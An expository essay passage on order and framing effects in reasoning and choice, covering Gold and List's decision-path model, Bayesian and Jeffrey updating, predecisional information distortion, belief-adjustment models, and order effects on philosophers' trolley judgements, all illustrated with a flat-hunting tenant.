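Suppose the tenant is considering three statements about Park Road.

- *p*: the rent is more than a third of her pay.
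- *If p then q*: if the rent is more than a third of her pay, she should turn the flat down.
- *q*: she should turn the flat down.

A woman is deciding whether to rent a flat. She is disposed to accept that the rent is more than a third of her pay, and that she should turn the flat down if it is. But she loves the balcony, so she is also disposed to reject the conclusion that she should turn the flat down. If she considers the three claims in that order, she accepts the first two and then has to accept the conclusion, so she turns the flat down. If she considers the conclusion first, she rejects it and takes the flat. When she then accepts that the rent is more than a third of her pay, she has to give up her limit on rent.

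Any two of her dispositions imply that the remaining one is wrong, so the one she considers last always loses.

| Considered last | What she gives up | Park Road |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Her wish to take the flat | She turns it down |
| If *p* then *q* | Her limit on rent | She takes it |
| *p* | Her belief about the rent | She takes it |

In the bottom row, she has already decided to take the flat and to keep to her limit, so she concludes that the rent must be within that limit. This is a poor way to work out the rent, and perhaps nobody who had the figures would do it. Gold and List leave open how often people revise their factual beliefs to fit their principles.

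### Conflicts that are hard to notice

The tenant's dispositions are *implicitly inconsistent* because one consistent set of them, about the rent and her limit, implies that she should turn the flat down, while another, her feeling about the balcony, implies that she shouldn't. She never accepts a statement together with its negation, which would be an *explicit inconsistency*.

List proved that under the modus ponens rule, the verdict on a statement can depend on the path if and only if the person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent with respect to that statement. Suppose one consistent set of the tenant's opinions implies that she should turn the flat down, and another consistent set implies that she should not. If she starts with the first set, she accepts all of it and then has to accept that she should turn the flat down. If she starts with the second, she can reach the opposite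 verdict.

For the other direction, suppose she accepts a statement on some path. Either she was disposed to accept it, or it follows from statements she accepted earlier. The same is true of those earlier statements, so everything she accepts on a path follows from opinions she was disposed to hold. So if two paths lead to opposite verdicts, two sets of her opinions must imply opposite verdicts.

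A second theorem covers a person who, for each statement, is disposed to accept either it or its negation, but never both. Her verdict can depend on the path if and only if she fails to accept something that follows from her other opinions, as the tenant fails to accept *q*.

Such failures are easy to miss. Any two of the tenant's three opinions are consistent, so she could compare them in pairs and find nothing wrong. To be sure of finding every conflict, she would have to work out what her opinions imply in combination, and 20 opinions can form more than a million combinations.

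### Two wordings of the same choice

An implicit inconsistency makes a framing effect possible but doesn't guarantee one. Gold and List require two conditions. The *logical condition* is that two decision paths lead to opposite verdicts on the target. The *empirical condition* is that two ways of presenting the problem lead the person to follow those paths.

They apply this to a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. People imagined that a disease was expected to kill 600 people in the United States, and chose between two programmes to combat it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a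 one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same, but 78 per cent of this group chose the second.

Gold and List imagine a person who knows all the relevant facts and is disposed to accept two principles. The table shows how each wording could lead her to a verdict.

| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Facts she considers | One programme certainly saves some people, and the other may save nobody | One programme certainly lets some people die, and under the other perhaps nobody will |
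| Principle she applies | It is not worth risking that nobody is saved | It is unacceptable to consign some people to certain death |
| Verdict | The certain programme is better | The gamble is better |

The two principles conflict when she applies them to these programmes, but she doesn't notice because she stops once she has a verdict. Even if she has already answered the question in the "saved" wording and is now disposed to prefer the certain programme, the "die" wording can still lead her to choose the gamble, because she reaches the other principle first and it overrides her disposition.

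Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation is *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and avoid risk when they see gains but seek it when they see losses. Gold and List point out that framing effects also occur without any risk. For example, people judge beef labelled "75% lean" differently from beef labelled "25% fat". Gold and List consider it an advantage of their model that it can cover both kinds of case.

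### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

The model also covers framing effects caused by changing how people are asked for a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported one such effect in 1971, using pairs of gambles like these.

| Gamble | Win | Lose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 80% chance of $2.00 | 20% chance of $1.00 | $1.40 |
| Riskier | 20% chance of $9.00 | 80% chance of $0.50 | $1.40 |

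People tended to choose the safer gamble to play but ask a higher price for the riskier one. In a later casino study, 81 per cent of those who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one. Some became actual money pumps, repeatedly paying the experimenters to switch between the gambles without ever playing them.

Gold and List again suppose that people accept two conflicting principles. When two gambles have the same average payoff, one principle favours the better chance of winning and the other favours the bigger prize. Asking people which gamble they would play directs their attention to the chances, and asking them to price the gambles directs it to the money. In this case, Gold and List have some evidence for the empirical condition. In a 1989 study, Schkade and Johnson measured how long people looked at each kind of information. People whose preferences reversed spent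 a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing.

### Doubts about the model

For the disease problem, the empirical condition has less support. In *The Logic of Framing*, den Haan (2015) objects that Gold and List don't specify what leads a person onto one path or another. If a theorist can assign paths after seeing the answers, the model can accommodate almost any pair of answers. The model makes a prediction only when other evidence, such as where people look, shows which considerations came first.

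The disease data also come from two separate groups, so they don't show anyone reversing a choice, as Gold and List acknowledge. If the groups were alike, though, at least half of people would change their choice with the wording, since 72 per cent chose the certain programme under the "saved" wording and only 22 per cent did under the "die" wording.

Another objection is that a change of wording may convey information, as frog's legs on the menu did for the restaurant customer. Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud proposed in 2009 that people take a positive description as a sign of good news. If sellers mention the fruit in a drink more often when the drink is good, the label "90% pure fruit juice" is better news than "10% added sugar". This works for fruit juice, but den Haan finds it less convincing for the disease problem, where each wording describes both programmes in the same kind of terms,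 so a hopeful tone should help both equally.

The model also treats principles as all or nothing. The principle that it is not worth risking saving nobody would favour a programme certain to save one person over a programme with a one in three chance of saving 600. Few people would agree, so those who chose the certain programme presumably gave some weight to the number of people saved. Gold and List reply that a calculation of risk can be one of a person's reasons, but the two principles in their example include no such calculation.

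The modus ponens rule is also questionable, because people sometimes reverse earlier verdicts. Gold and List mention an alternative, the *modus tollens rule*, under which a person keeps her disposition on the new statement and revises something she accepted before. If the tenant follows this rule and considers *q* last, she keeps her wish to take Park Road and gives up either her limit on rent or her belief about the cost. Her disposition on whichever statement she considers last always stands, so her verdicts can still depend on the order even though she revises earlier ones.

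She could avoid this by ranking her opinions by how sure she is of them, without ties, and always giving up the lowest-ranked opinion in a conflict. Once she had considered all three statements, her verdict would be the same whatever order she took them in. But she would have to remember every statement, including those she had given up, and not stop early.

An experiment by Takemura (1994), which den Haan describes, suggests that time to think can reduce the effect. Takemura gave people the disease problem and asked some to think for ten seconds and others for three minutes. The table shows how many of the 41 people in each condition chose the certain programme.

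| Time to think | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 29 | 13 |
| Three minutes | 24 | 23 |

This result is a problem for the modus ponens rule. Under this rule, a person who starts with one principle and then thinks of the other should reject the second, however long she thinks, because it conflicts with what she has already accepted. Either people revised their first thoughts, or three minutes was enough for them to restate the problem in their own words, so that the wording no longer determined which principle they started with. In the second case, the rule could still be right, and only the empirical condition would have failed.

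### Why certain facts can come in any order

Someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule ends up with the same beliefs whatever order she learns the facts in, as long as she is certain of them and takes them all into account. Suppose the tenant thinks Mill Lane is as likely to be damp as dry, so the odds of damp are 1 to 1. She then learns that the hall smells musty, which is four times as likely in a damp flat as in a dry one, and that the ceiling has no stains, which is half as likely in a damp flat as in a dry one. She multiplies the odds by 4 for the smell and by ½ for the ceiling, which gives 2 to 1 in either order.

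| Order | Start | After one fact | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, ceiling | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Ceiling, smell | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 |

She ends with a probability of two thirds that the flat is damp, because 4 × ½ and ½ × 4 are the same.

The final odds don't depend on the order of the facts, even if the facts aren't independent. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, have talked to each other and both tell her that the flat is damp. A's word alone would multiply the odds by 4, and B's alone by 3. If she hears A first, B's word then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and if she hears B first, A's word then multiplies them by only 2. The odds rise by a factor of 6 in either order. In general, if H is the claim that the flat is damp and E and F are the two facts, the combined factor is P(E and F | H) / P(E and F | not H), which is the same in either order because "E and F" means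 the same as "F and E".

She only has to remember the current odds if the facts are independent of each other among damp flats and among dry ones. Otherwise she also has to remember the relevant facts, or she will count the neighbours' shared opinion twice.

Order matters again if she stops before she has all the facts. Suppose she turns a flat down as soon as the odds of damp reach 3 to 1. If she notices the smell first, she leaves without looking at the ceiling, but if she looks at the ceiling first, the odds never rise above 2 to 1 and she keeps considering the flat. The agent's choice of what to mention first may itself be evidence, as with the order of viewings.

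### When the evidence is uncertain

Often the tenant won't have a fact she can be certain of. She may only think she smells something musty, in a hall where somebody has been cooking. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. She first sets a new probability *e* that the flat is damp, based on all her evidence. She then leaves unchanged how likely any other claim A would be if the flat were damp, and how likely it would be if the flat were dry. Her new probability for A is *e* × P(A | damp) + (1 − *e*) × P(A | dry).

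Suppose she starts at 50 per cent, the faint smell raises her to 80 per cent, and a look at the ceiling in poor light lowers her to 67 per cent. If she adopted the same two numbers in reverse order, she would go to 67 per cent and finish at 80, because on a single question the last number replaces all the earlier ones.

Hartry Field answered this in 1978. The 67 per cent reflects the smell as well as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure what she learned from the ceiling. Rudolf Carnap had already made this point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, according to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. Field instead measured what she learned by the change in her odds. The smell raised them from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4, and the ceiling lowered them from 4:1 to 2:1, a factor of ½. These are the same factors as in the example where the facts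 were certain, and they give 67 per cent in either order.

Field's solution also works when two experiences bear on different questions. Wagner uses a numerical example from Jeffrey, which we can apply to whether Mill Lane is damp and whether its neighbours are noisy. The tenant initially gives a 10 per cent chance to damp with noisy neighbours, 20 per cent to damp with quiet ones, 40 per cent to dry with noisy ones and 30 per cent to dry with quiet ones. A smell then leads her to put damp at 50 per cent, and a sound through the wall leads her to put noisy neighbours at 50 per cent. The table compares this order with two ways of reversing it.

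| Updating | Damp | Noisy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 50% |
| Smell, then sound | 48.9% | 50% |
| Sound, then smell, with the same probabilities | 50% | 45.2% |
| Sound, then smell, with the same factors | 48.9% | 50% |

In the original order, the smell lowers her probability of noisy neighbours to 45.2 per cent, because she associates damp with quiet ones. The sound brings it back up to 50. If the sound comes first and she still settles on 50 per cent, she has learned nothing from it. To reflect the same evidence from the sound as in the original order, her probability should rise to 54.8 per cent. Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that the order of two fixed sets of probabilities makes no difference if and only if updating on either question leaves the probabilities on the other unchanged.

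Daniel Garber objected to Field's account in 1980. If each glance at the ceiling multiplies an observer's odds of damp by 1.5, ten glances take them from even to nearly 58 to 1, although she has seen nothing new. Wagner replies that the factor in Field's mathematics can represent what she learns, which may be almost nothing from a repeated glance, so it needn't be fixed for each physical stimulus. This reply works, but someone then has to judge how much each experience taught her before the mathematics can guarantee that order won't matter.

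Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends Jeffrey's rule by distinguishing the order of the probabilities from the order of the experiences behind them. In the tenant's first example, looking at the ceiling lowered the probability of damp from 80 to 67 per cent. In the reversed sequence, the look raised it from 50 to 67 per cent. She can't have seen the same thing both times, because a clean ceiling is evidence against damp. Reversing the order of the probabilities therefore doesn't reverse the order of the experiences.

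Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that this defence moves the problem without solving it. On her view, either Jeffrey's rule is defective because the order of its inputs matters, or it has the wrong kind of inputs. A comparison with Bayes's rule, which applies to facts learned with certainty, supports her. "The ceiling has no stains" means the same whatever the tenant believed beforehand, while "damp is now 67 per cent likely" already depends on her earlier beliefs. Anyone who wants a rule for getting from experiences to beliefs will find Jeffrey's incomplete, but this matters less to someone who only wants to know how her other beliefs should change once she has settled on a new probability.

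### Finding out that the evidence was bad

A harder case arises when the tenant learns she was wrong to trust an experience. Suppose the musty smell raises her probability that the flat is damp from 50 to 80 per cent, and she then notices that the smell came from her own wet coat. She should go back to 50 per cent, but Jeffrey's rule may prevent this. Before the smell, she thought her coat had nothing to do with whether the flat was damp. The rule keeps her probabilities given damp and given dry unchanged, so she still treats the coat and the damp as unrelated after the smell, and learning about the coat leaves her at 80 per cent. If she had noticed the coat first, she would have discounted the smell and stayed at 50.

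Jonathan Weisberg called this phenomenon *perceptual undermining* in 2009 and argued that it was a problem for Jeffrey's rule and for Bayesian accounts of belief in general. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, and Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, disagree. In this case, at least, the tenant can avoid the problem by treating the smell itself as the fact she has learned. A wet coat and a damp wall are then rival explanations of the smell, so finding one makes the other less likely, and she reaches the same conclusion in either order. But she has to realise, before she updates, that the smell might have another source.

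### What a maximiser takes as given

If she doesn't realise this, maximising won't protect her. Suppose Mill Lane is worth 10 to her if it is dry and 1 if it is damp, while Park Road is worth 4. If she notices her coat first, she thinks damp is 50 per cent likely, so Mill Lane is worth 5.5 on average and she rents it. If she notices her coat last, she ends up thinking damp is 80 per cent likely, so Mill Lane is worth only 2.8 on average and she rents Park Road. Both times she chooses the flat with the higher expected value. Comparing the flats more carefully can't correct her mistake, because she made it before she began comparing them.

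The order of considerations can also settle a person's values. In Gold and List's treatment of the disease problem, the verdict is a ranking of the two programmes. A person who thinks first about lives saved may permanently keep the ranking she reaches, while another who thinks first about deaths may keep the opposite one. Both can then satisfy every condition for maximising, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though they differ only because of the order of their thoughts. To prevent this, each would have to consider both principles before ranking the programmes, and resolve the conflict between the principles without relying on which came to mind first.

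## Experiments on the order of evidence and of moral cases

By choosing which facts to mention first, a letting agent can influence what a tenant thinks of first. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) tested whether controlling the order of the facts can lead people to choose an option they had judged worse.

### An early lead for the worse restaurant

The experiment had two sessions, two weeks apart. In the first, each participant chose between two restaurants. Suppose she preferred A to B. She then compared B with a third restaurant, C, and altered C's description until she found the two equally attractive. By her own standards, the altered C was therefore worse than A. The researchers used a second set of three restaurants to get another pair as a control.

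In the second session she chose between A and the altered C. The researchers arranged the information for each person to favour the worse restaurant. As Perfors explains in *Making bad choices, again*, they put that restaurant's strongest feature first, to give it an early lead, and its second-strongest last, in case late information also had an advantage. They also merged nine features into six so that people wouldn't recognise the restaurants, and paired the better restaurant's best points with weaker ones.

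About 62 per cent of people then chose the worse restaurant, compared with 41 per cent for the control pair, according to a summary by the Stanford Center on Longevity, also titled *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*. (Perfors gives the first figure as 61.) People who chose the worse restaurant were as confident as those who chose the better one. The researchers also asked people whether they had slanted the information, and the answers were unrelated to how much people had done so.

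The obvious criticism is that 41 per cent is already high, because hardly anyone with stable preferences would have chosen the worse restaurant from the control pair. Tastes in restaurants change with mood, and two weeks is long enough for them to change. Nobody had compared A directly with the altered C either. The researchers inferred that C was worse from a chain of comparisons, which fails if a participant matched the restaurants carelessly or had cyclic preferences.

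Suppose each person either kept her earlier preference or chose at random. For 41 people in 100 to pick the worse restaurant from the control pair, 82 must have chosen at random, leaving 18 with a firm preference. The arrangement could then have produced the 62 per cent by leading 62 of those 82 to pick the worse restaurant, without overturning any firm preference. It must have had some effect, because random choice alone would not be expected to take the share above half. But the experiment is better evidence that a clever arrangement can decide a close choice than that it can make people take something they clearly like less. Since the researchers also chose which features to pair up, some of the effect may not come from order.

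### Reading new facts in the leader's favour

Russo and colleagues attribute the result to *predecisional information distortion*. After the first fact or two, a person tentatively favours one option and then interprets each new fact as more favourable to it than she otherwise would.

Suppose the tenant compares Mill Lane and Park Road on four features. The rent favours Mill Lane by 2 points, while the light, the kitchen and the balcony each favour Park Road by 1, so Park Road is better by 1 point overall. But she shifts her score for each new fact by half a point towards whichever flat is ahead.

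| Order of facts | Lead after each fact | She rents |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, light, kitchen, balcony | Mill Lane by 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | Mill Lane |
| Light, kitchen, balcony, rent | Park Road by 1, 2.5, 4, 2.5 | Park Road |

This is more dangerous than a fixed bonus for the current favourite, because the leading option gains another half point with every fact she hears. It also differs from the logical model of decision paths, in which an early verdict overrides later considerations but doesn't change how strong they seem.

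*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews the evidence. Researchers typically ask people to rate each fact as it arrives and to say which option is ahead. The ratings tend to favour the leader, but that could be because people who like Mill Lane for its low rent also happen to care little about balconies. To address this, DeKay and colleagues included facts that were identical for both options. When two flats both had "tasteful, newly renovated interiors", people still read the description in the leader's favour, and this slant predicted which flat they chose.

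In experiments that vary only the order of the information, the share of people who choose a given option typically changes by 20 to 30 percentage points. Everyone sees the same facts before choosing, so nobody can miss any by stopping early. Paying people for accuracy does not remove the distortion. *Leader-Driven Primacy* (Carlson, Meloy and Russo, 2006), a companion to the restaurant experiment, found that early information had an advantage even when one brand was inferior and when people did not have to say which brand was ahead.

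In *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness*, Russo and Chaxel (2010) had students choose between two beach resorts, Club Zephyr and Club Helios, after reading five passages that the researchers had rewritten until they favoured neither. Some students also watched the same two commercials, one for each resort, either before or after the passages. Zephyr's commercial was more appealing, and 15 of the 22 students who saw only the commercials preferred Zephyr. The table shows the results for the main groups, with distortion measured in points on a nine-point scale.

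| Commercials | Chose Zephyr | Average distortion | Never changed their leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.47 | 42% |
| Before the passages | 68% | 1.02 | 70% |
| After the passages | 52% | 0.41 | 52% |

Students who saw the commercials first distorted the neutral passages more than twice as much as those who saw them last, a statistically significant difference. The evidence that this changed their choices is weaker. Thirty of the 44 students who saw the commercials first chose Zephyr, compared with 23 of the 44 who saw them last, which fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated the commercials' importance to their decision at about 19 points out of 100. So students knew that the commercials had influenced them directly, but apparently not that the commercials had also distorted their reading of the passages.

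DeKay reports that distortion disappeared in a 2004 experiment by Carlson and Pearo when people studied detailed descriptions of the features, and of how good or bad each could be, before choosing. A tenant could do something similar by deciding how much a balcony is worth to her before she hears which flat has one.

### When the last piece of evidence counts most

Early information doesn't always have more influence than late information. DeKay cites two studies of physicians making diagnoses, one of which found that late information had more influence and the other no order effect. He suggests that the method may explain these results, because the physicians answered more questions about the later evidence.

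An older theory predicts an advantage for late information in many such cases. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published their *belief-adjustment model*, in which a person starts from her current belief and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. The formula is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R].

Sₖ is the strength of her belief after *k* pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is how strongly the latest piece seems to count. R is the point she judges it against. When she treats evidence as simply for or against a claim, R is 0 and s runs from −1 to 1. The weight wₖ depends on what she already believes. It is β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence and αSₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence, where β and α measure how sensitive she is to each kind.

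These weights produce a contrast effect, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. The more strongly a person believes something, the more bad news lowers her belief and the less good news raises it.

Suppose the tenant is judging whether a landlord is reliable. Her belief starts at 0.5, and α and β are both 1. One former tenant's praise has a strength of 0.6, and another's complaint has a strength of −0.6.

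| Order | After the first report | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, complaint | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Complaint, praise | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

She trusts the landlord more than twice as much if the praise comes last. With these values of α and β, the gap between the two final beliefs is the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever she believed at the start. If both reports are favourable, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2, she ends at 0.84 in either order. In each of these cases, someone who updated by Bayes's rule would reach the same final belief in either order.

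The prediction changes if she hears everything before forming a judgement. With a short series of simple items, Hogarth and Einhorn expect her to start from her first impression and make one adjustment for the rest combined, so early evidence has more influence. If the items are complicated, they expect her to work through them one at a time even when nobody has asked for a running judgement, so late evidence again has more influence. In a long series, early evidence gains influence because people become tired or set in their views and adjust less.

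*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the predictions for conflicting evidence, both between groups and within the same people. Later evidence had significantly more influence, the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and training did not remove it. In the three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification signal. Repeated trials with feedback had taught them how reliable each clue was, but the order of the clues still affected their beliefs. Professional experience may not help either. In Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts's *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, the order of information influenced experienced tax advisers but not inexperienced ones, who were instead influenced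 by what the client wanted.

The two theories conflict, because the contrast effect makes a strong belief especially vulnerable to bad news, while distortion makes bad news seem less bad when an option has a strong lead. Distortion is usually measured by having people update their preference after every fact, and Hogarth and Einhorn predict that late evidence will have more influence under this procedure. The kind of judgement may matter, since most of the evidence for the effect of an early lead comes from people choosing between products, flats or gambles, whereas the tests of belief adjustment ask people how likely a claim is. The physicians' diagnoses are closer to the second kind, but the division isn't clean, since distortion also occurs in legal decisions. Neither theory by itself settles whether an agent should mention the balcony first or last, and Russo and colleagues sensibly placed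 favourable information in both positions.

### Philosophers and runaway trolleys

Moral philosophers often test a principle by comparing cases, so their conclusions could depend on which case they consider first. In the *trolley problem*, the best-known family of cases, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups. The cases included trolley problems, pairs of scenarios contrasting harmful acts with harmful omissions, and pairs about *moral luck*, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who happens not to. The order of the cases influenced all three groups to a similar degree.

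*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) followed this up with a larger study designed to give expertise a better chance of making a difference. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was always *Switch*, diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it kills one person. The other was either *Push*, shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, or *Drop*, pulling a lever that drops someone into its path. The table gives the average ratings across all participants.

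| Case | Rating when first | Rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of Switch shifted by a full point, from slightly good to slightly bad, while ratings of Push hardly changed. The order affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. If the groups were alike, at least a fifth of people would have compared the cases differently in the other order.

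Expertise did not clearly reduce the effect. Among the 99 professors of philosophy who specialised in ethics and whose answers could be compared, 26 per cent rated the cases equally when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. Those who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, did not show smaller effects either. These subgroups were small, and the difference in shift between the ethics specialists and the other philosophers was not significant.

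The comparison between philosophers and others is more reliable because the groups were larger. The study had enough participants to rule out a large benefit from training, but not a small one. Philosophers' judgments of whether the two trolley cases were equivalent showed a slightly smaller order effect than other people's, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, and fewer of them rated the two cases equally (39 per cent against 54). The instructions therefore changed their judgements but did not reduce the order effect. However, a minute or two is very little time for philosophical reflection, so the result is only weak evidence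 about someone who has spent a month writing a paper on trolley cases.

The same people answered two questions modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One question described the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths. On the first question, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32 per cent when they were described as lives saved, compared with 83 and 43 per cent of the others. In both groups, answers to the second question moved towards those given under the first question's wording.

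### What an earlier case can teach

A philosopher who has just condemned pushing the hiker may see more clearly that saving the five involves killing somebody, and she may reasonably judge Switch with that in mind. If so, her judgement of Switch is better informed after Push than it would be if she considered Switch alone, and it would be odd to call the difference a bias.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, defend intuitive judgements against the argument that they are unreliable because the order of the cases influences them. They reply that this argument rests on an ambiguous principle. On one reading, a judgement is unreliable if an earlier case changes it. They accept that there is good evidence of such changes but reject the principle, because learning from one case and applying the lesson to the next is an ordinary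 part of thinking. On the other reading, a judgement is unreliable if it still depends on the order once a person has taken in all the cases. They consider the evidence for this kind of dependence weak, and add that the principle would count equally against careful deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, which are sensitive to order in the same way.

The trolley ratings are mostly evidence of the first kind. Participants rated one case before seeing the other, and nobody invited them to revise their first answer. Given the chance, those who saw Switch first might have rated it more harshly after reading Push, and the two groups might then have agreed. Learning would also explain why the order affected ratings of Switch more than ratings of Push. If people are less sure about Switch, it makes sense for them to adjust that judgement to fit their firmer one about Push.

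The explanation is less convincing for philosophers who already knew the cases. About 77 per cent of the philosophers were familiar with trolley problems and with the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. They had little to learn from reading Push again. Yet their order effects were no smaller than those of other philosophers, and neither were those of people who said that their opinions were already stable. Perhaps reading Push reminded them of a consideration they knew but weren't thinking about. That would make the change understandable, but it would also mean that their views depended on the latest reminder and were less stable than they believed.

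Judgements about principles are a better test, because participants made them after reading all the cases. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, compared with 46 per cent after seeing Push first. Learning can't easily explain the difference, since both groups had read the same cases. This result would be the strongest evidence against Horne and Livengood's defence, but it did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59 and 62 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that this may be because the surrounding questions were different.

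In the questions about disease and nuclear accidents, people may have noticed that the second problem resembled the first and tried to answer consistently. That is a respectable reason for the second answer to depend on the first, but it doesn't justify the effect of the wording on the first answer. David Mandel has argued that this effect could also be reasonable, if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording would then have mattered just as much in the second question, but it mattered less, and that experts would presumably know the numbers were meant to be exact.

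Learning explains the order effects for restaurants and beach resorts least well. A student who has just watched a commercial for a resort can reasonably interpret a passage about its atmosphere differently. But a student who watches the commercial afterwards can reconsider the passage in light of it. If both students use everything they have seen, they should reach the same view of the resort. The order can matter only if students infer something from it, such as that a resort shows its most important information first, or if the second student doesn't reconsider the passage.

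## Whether people who try to maximise are less affected

Training did little to protect philosophers from order effects, but a strong wish to find the best option might protect people better. A tenant who wants the best flat in town will probably keep looking after she has found a good one, and will go back to compare the first with the last. An agent would then gain less by showing her a particular flat first.

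However much someone wants the best flat, they may run out of time before the third viewing, forget what the first was like, or come to like it more because they saw it first. Psychologists have mostly measured how much people want the best and how much they say they search, so their results cover only part of the problem.

### Three kinds of statement in one score

Most studies of maximising as a trait use the 13 statements that Schwartz and colleagues published in 2002, and many add up the answers into one score. In *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures* (2011), Rim, Turner and colleagues sort the statements into three groups. Six are about searching, such as trying other radio stations while fairly happy with the current one. Four are about difficulty in deciding, such as struggling to pick a video to rent. Three are about standards, such as never settling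 for second best.

People who agree with one group of statements don't necessarily agree with the others. Among 638 students, search had a correlation of 0.34 with standards and 0.25 with difficulty, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Difficulty and standards were not significantly related. Rim and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't add the three groups into one score.

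Suppose two tenants, Anna and Ruth, rate each statement from 1 to 7.

| | Six search items | Four difficulty items | Three standards items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 each | 2 each | 6 each | 62 |
| Ruth | 4 each | 5 each | 6 each | 62 |

Anna and Ruth have the same score, but order would probably affect them differently. Anna is less likely to miss a good flat at the end of the list. Ruth may find decisions hard because she often thinks two flats are equally good or can't compare them. In those cases, the order of viewing can settle her choice.

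Cheek and Schwartz describe how later researchers disagreed about which statements to keep. In 2008, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse left out the statements about difficulty, and two revisions of their scale also removed those about search, so that mainly standards remained. In 2012, Turner and colleagues kept search and difficulty but left out standards. A laboratory experiment by Rim and colleagues gives some support to Turner and colleagues' approach, because people's scores for search and difficulty were related to how much they maximised, while their scores for standards were not.

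Cheek and Schwartz reply that it is unclear what maximising could mean without a wish for the best. They add that having high standards is different from wanting the best. A house seller who will accept any offer of at least $500,000 is a satisficer with high standards. Another seller who wants the highest offer, and takes $475,000 because nobody offers more, is a maximiser.

Their definition also requires a maximiser to search, so someone who buys whatever a consumer magazine rates highest is not a maximiser, even if she wants the best. Yet the order of the products in the shop can't affect her choice if the magazine names a single winner and the shop has it. She is then better protected from order effects than someone who compares 20 products and loses track of them.

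### High scorers and good decisions

In *Maximizers versus satisficers* (2007), Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff compared people's scores on the 2002 scale with how they made decisions. They recruited 360 people aged 18 to 88 around Pittsburgh, nearly half of them through social service organisations. The table shows how closely a high maximising score went with other habits people reported.

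| Reported habit | Correlation with maximising score |
|---|---|
| Feeling regret | 0.47 |
| Avoiding decisions | 0.37 |
| Deciding on the spur of the moment | 0.31 |
| Depending on others when deciding | 0.29 |
| Deciding logically and systematically | 0.06 |
| Deciding by intuition | 0.05 |
| Acting to deal with problems | −0.20 |

Parker and colleagues expected high scorers to report more systematic decisions and fewer spontaneous ones. Instead, high scorers reported more spontaneous decisions, and there was no significant relationship between scores and systematic decisions. The researchers suggest that people who put a decision off may end up making it in a hurry. If so, a tenant who wants the best flat could still be searching when her lease runs out, and take whichever flat she sees that day.

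The participants also took six tests of decision-making skill. One measured resistance to framing with 14 pairs of questions, such as judging the quality of beef described as "20% fat" or "80% lean". People answered the positive versions first and the negative versions several tasks later, so each person's two answers could be compared. People who scored higher on maximising were slightly less resistant to framing, but the relationship was not statistically significant. With more than 300 people, chance alone would usually move a correlation by no more than about 0.11 in either direction, so the trait is unlikely to give strong protection against framing.

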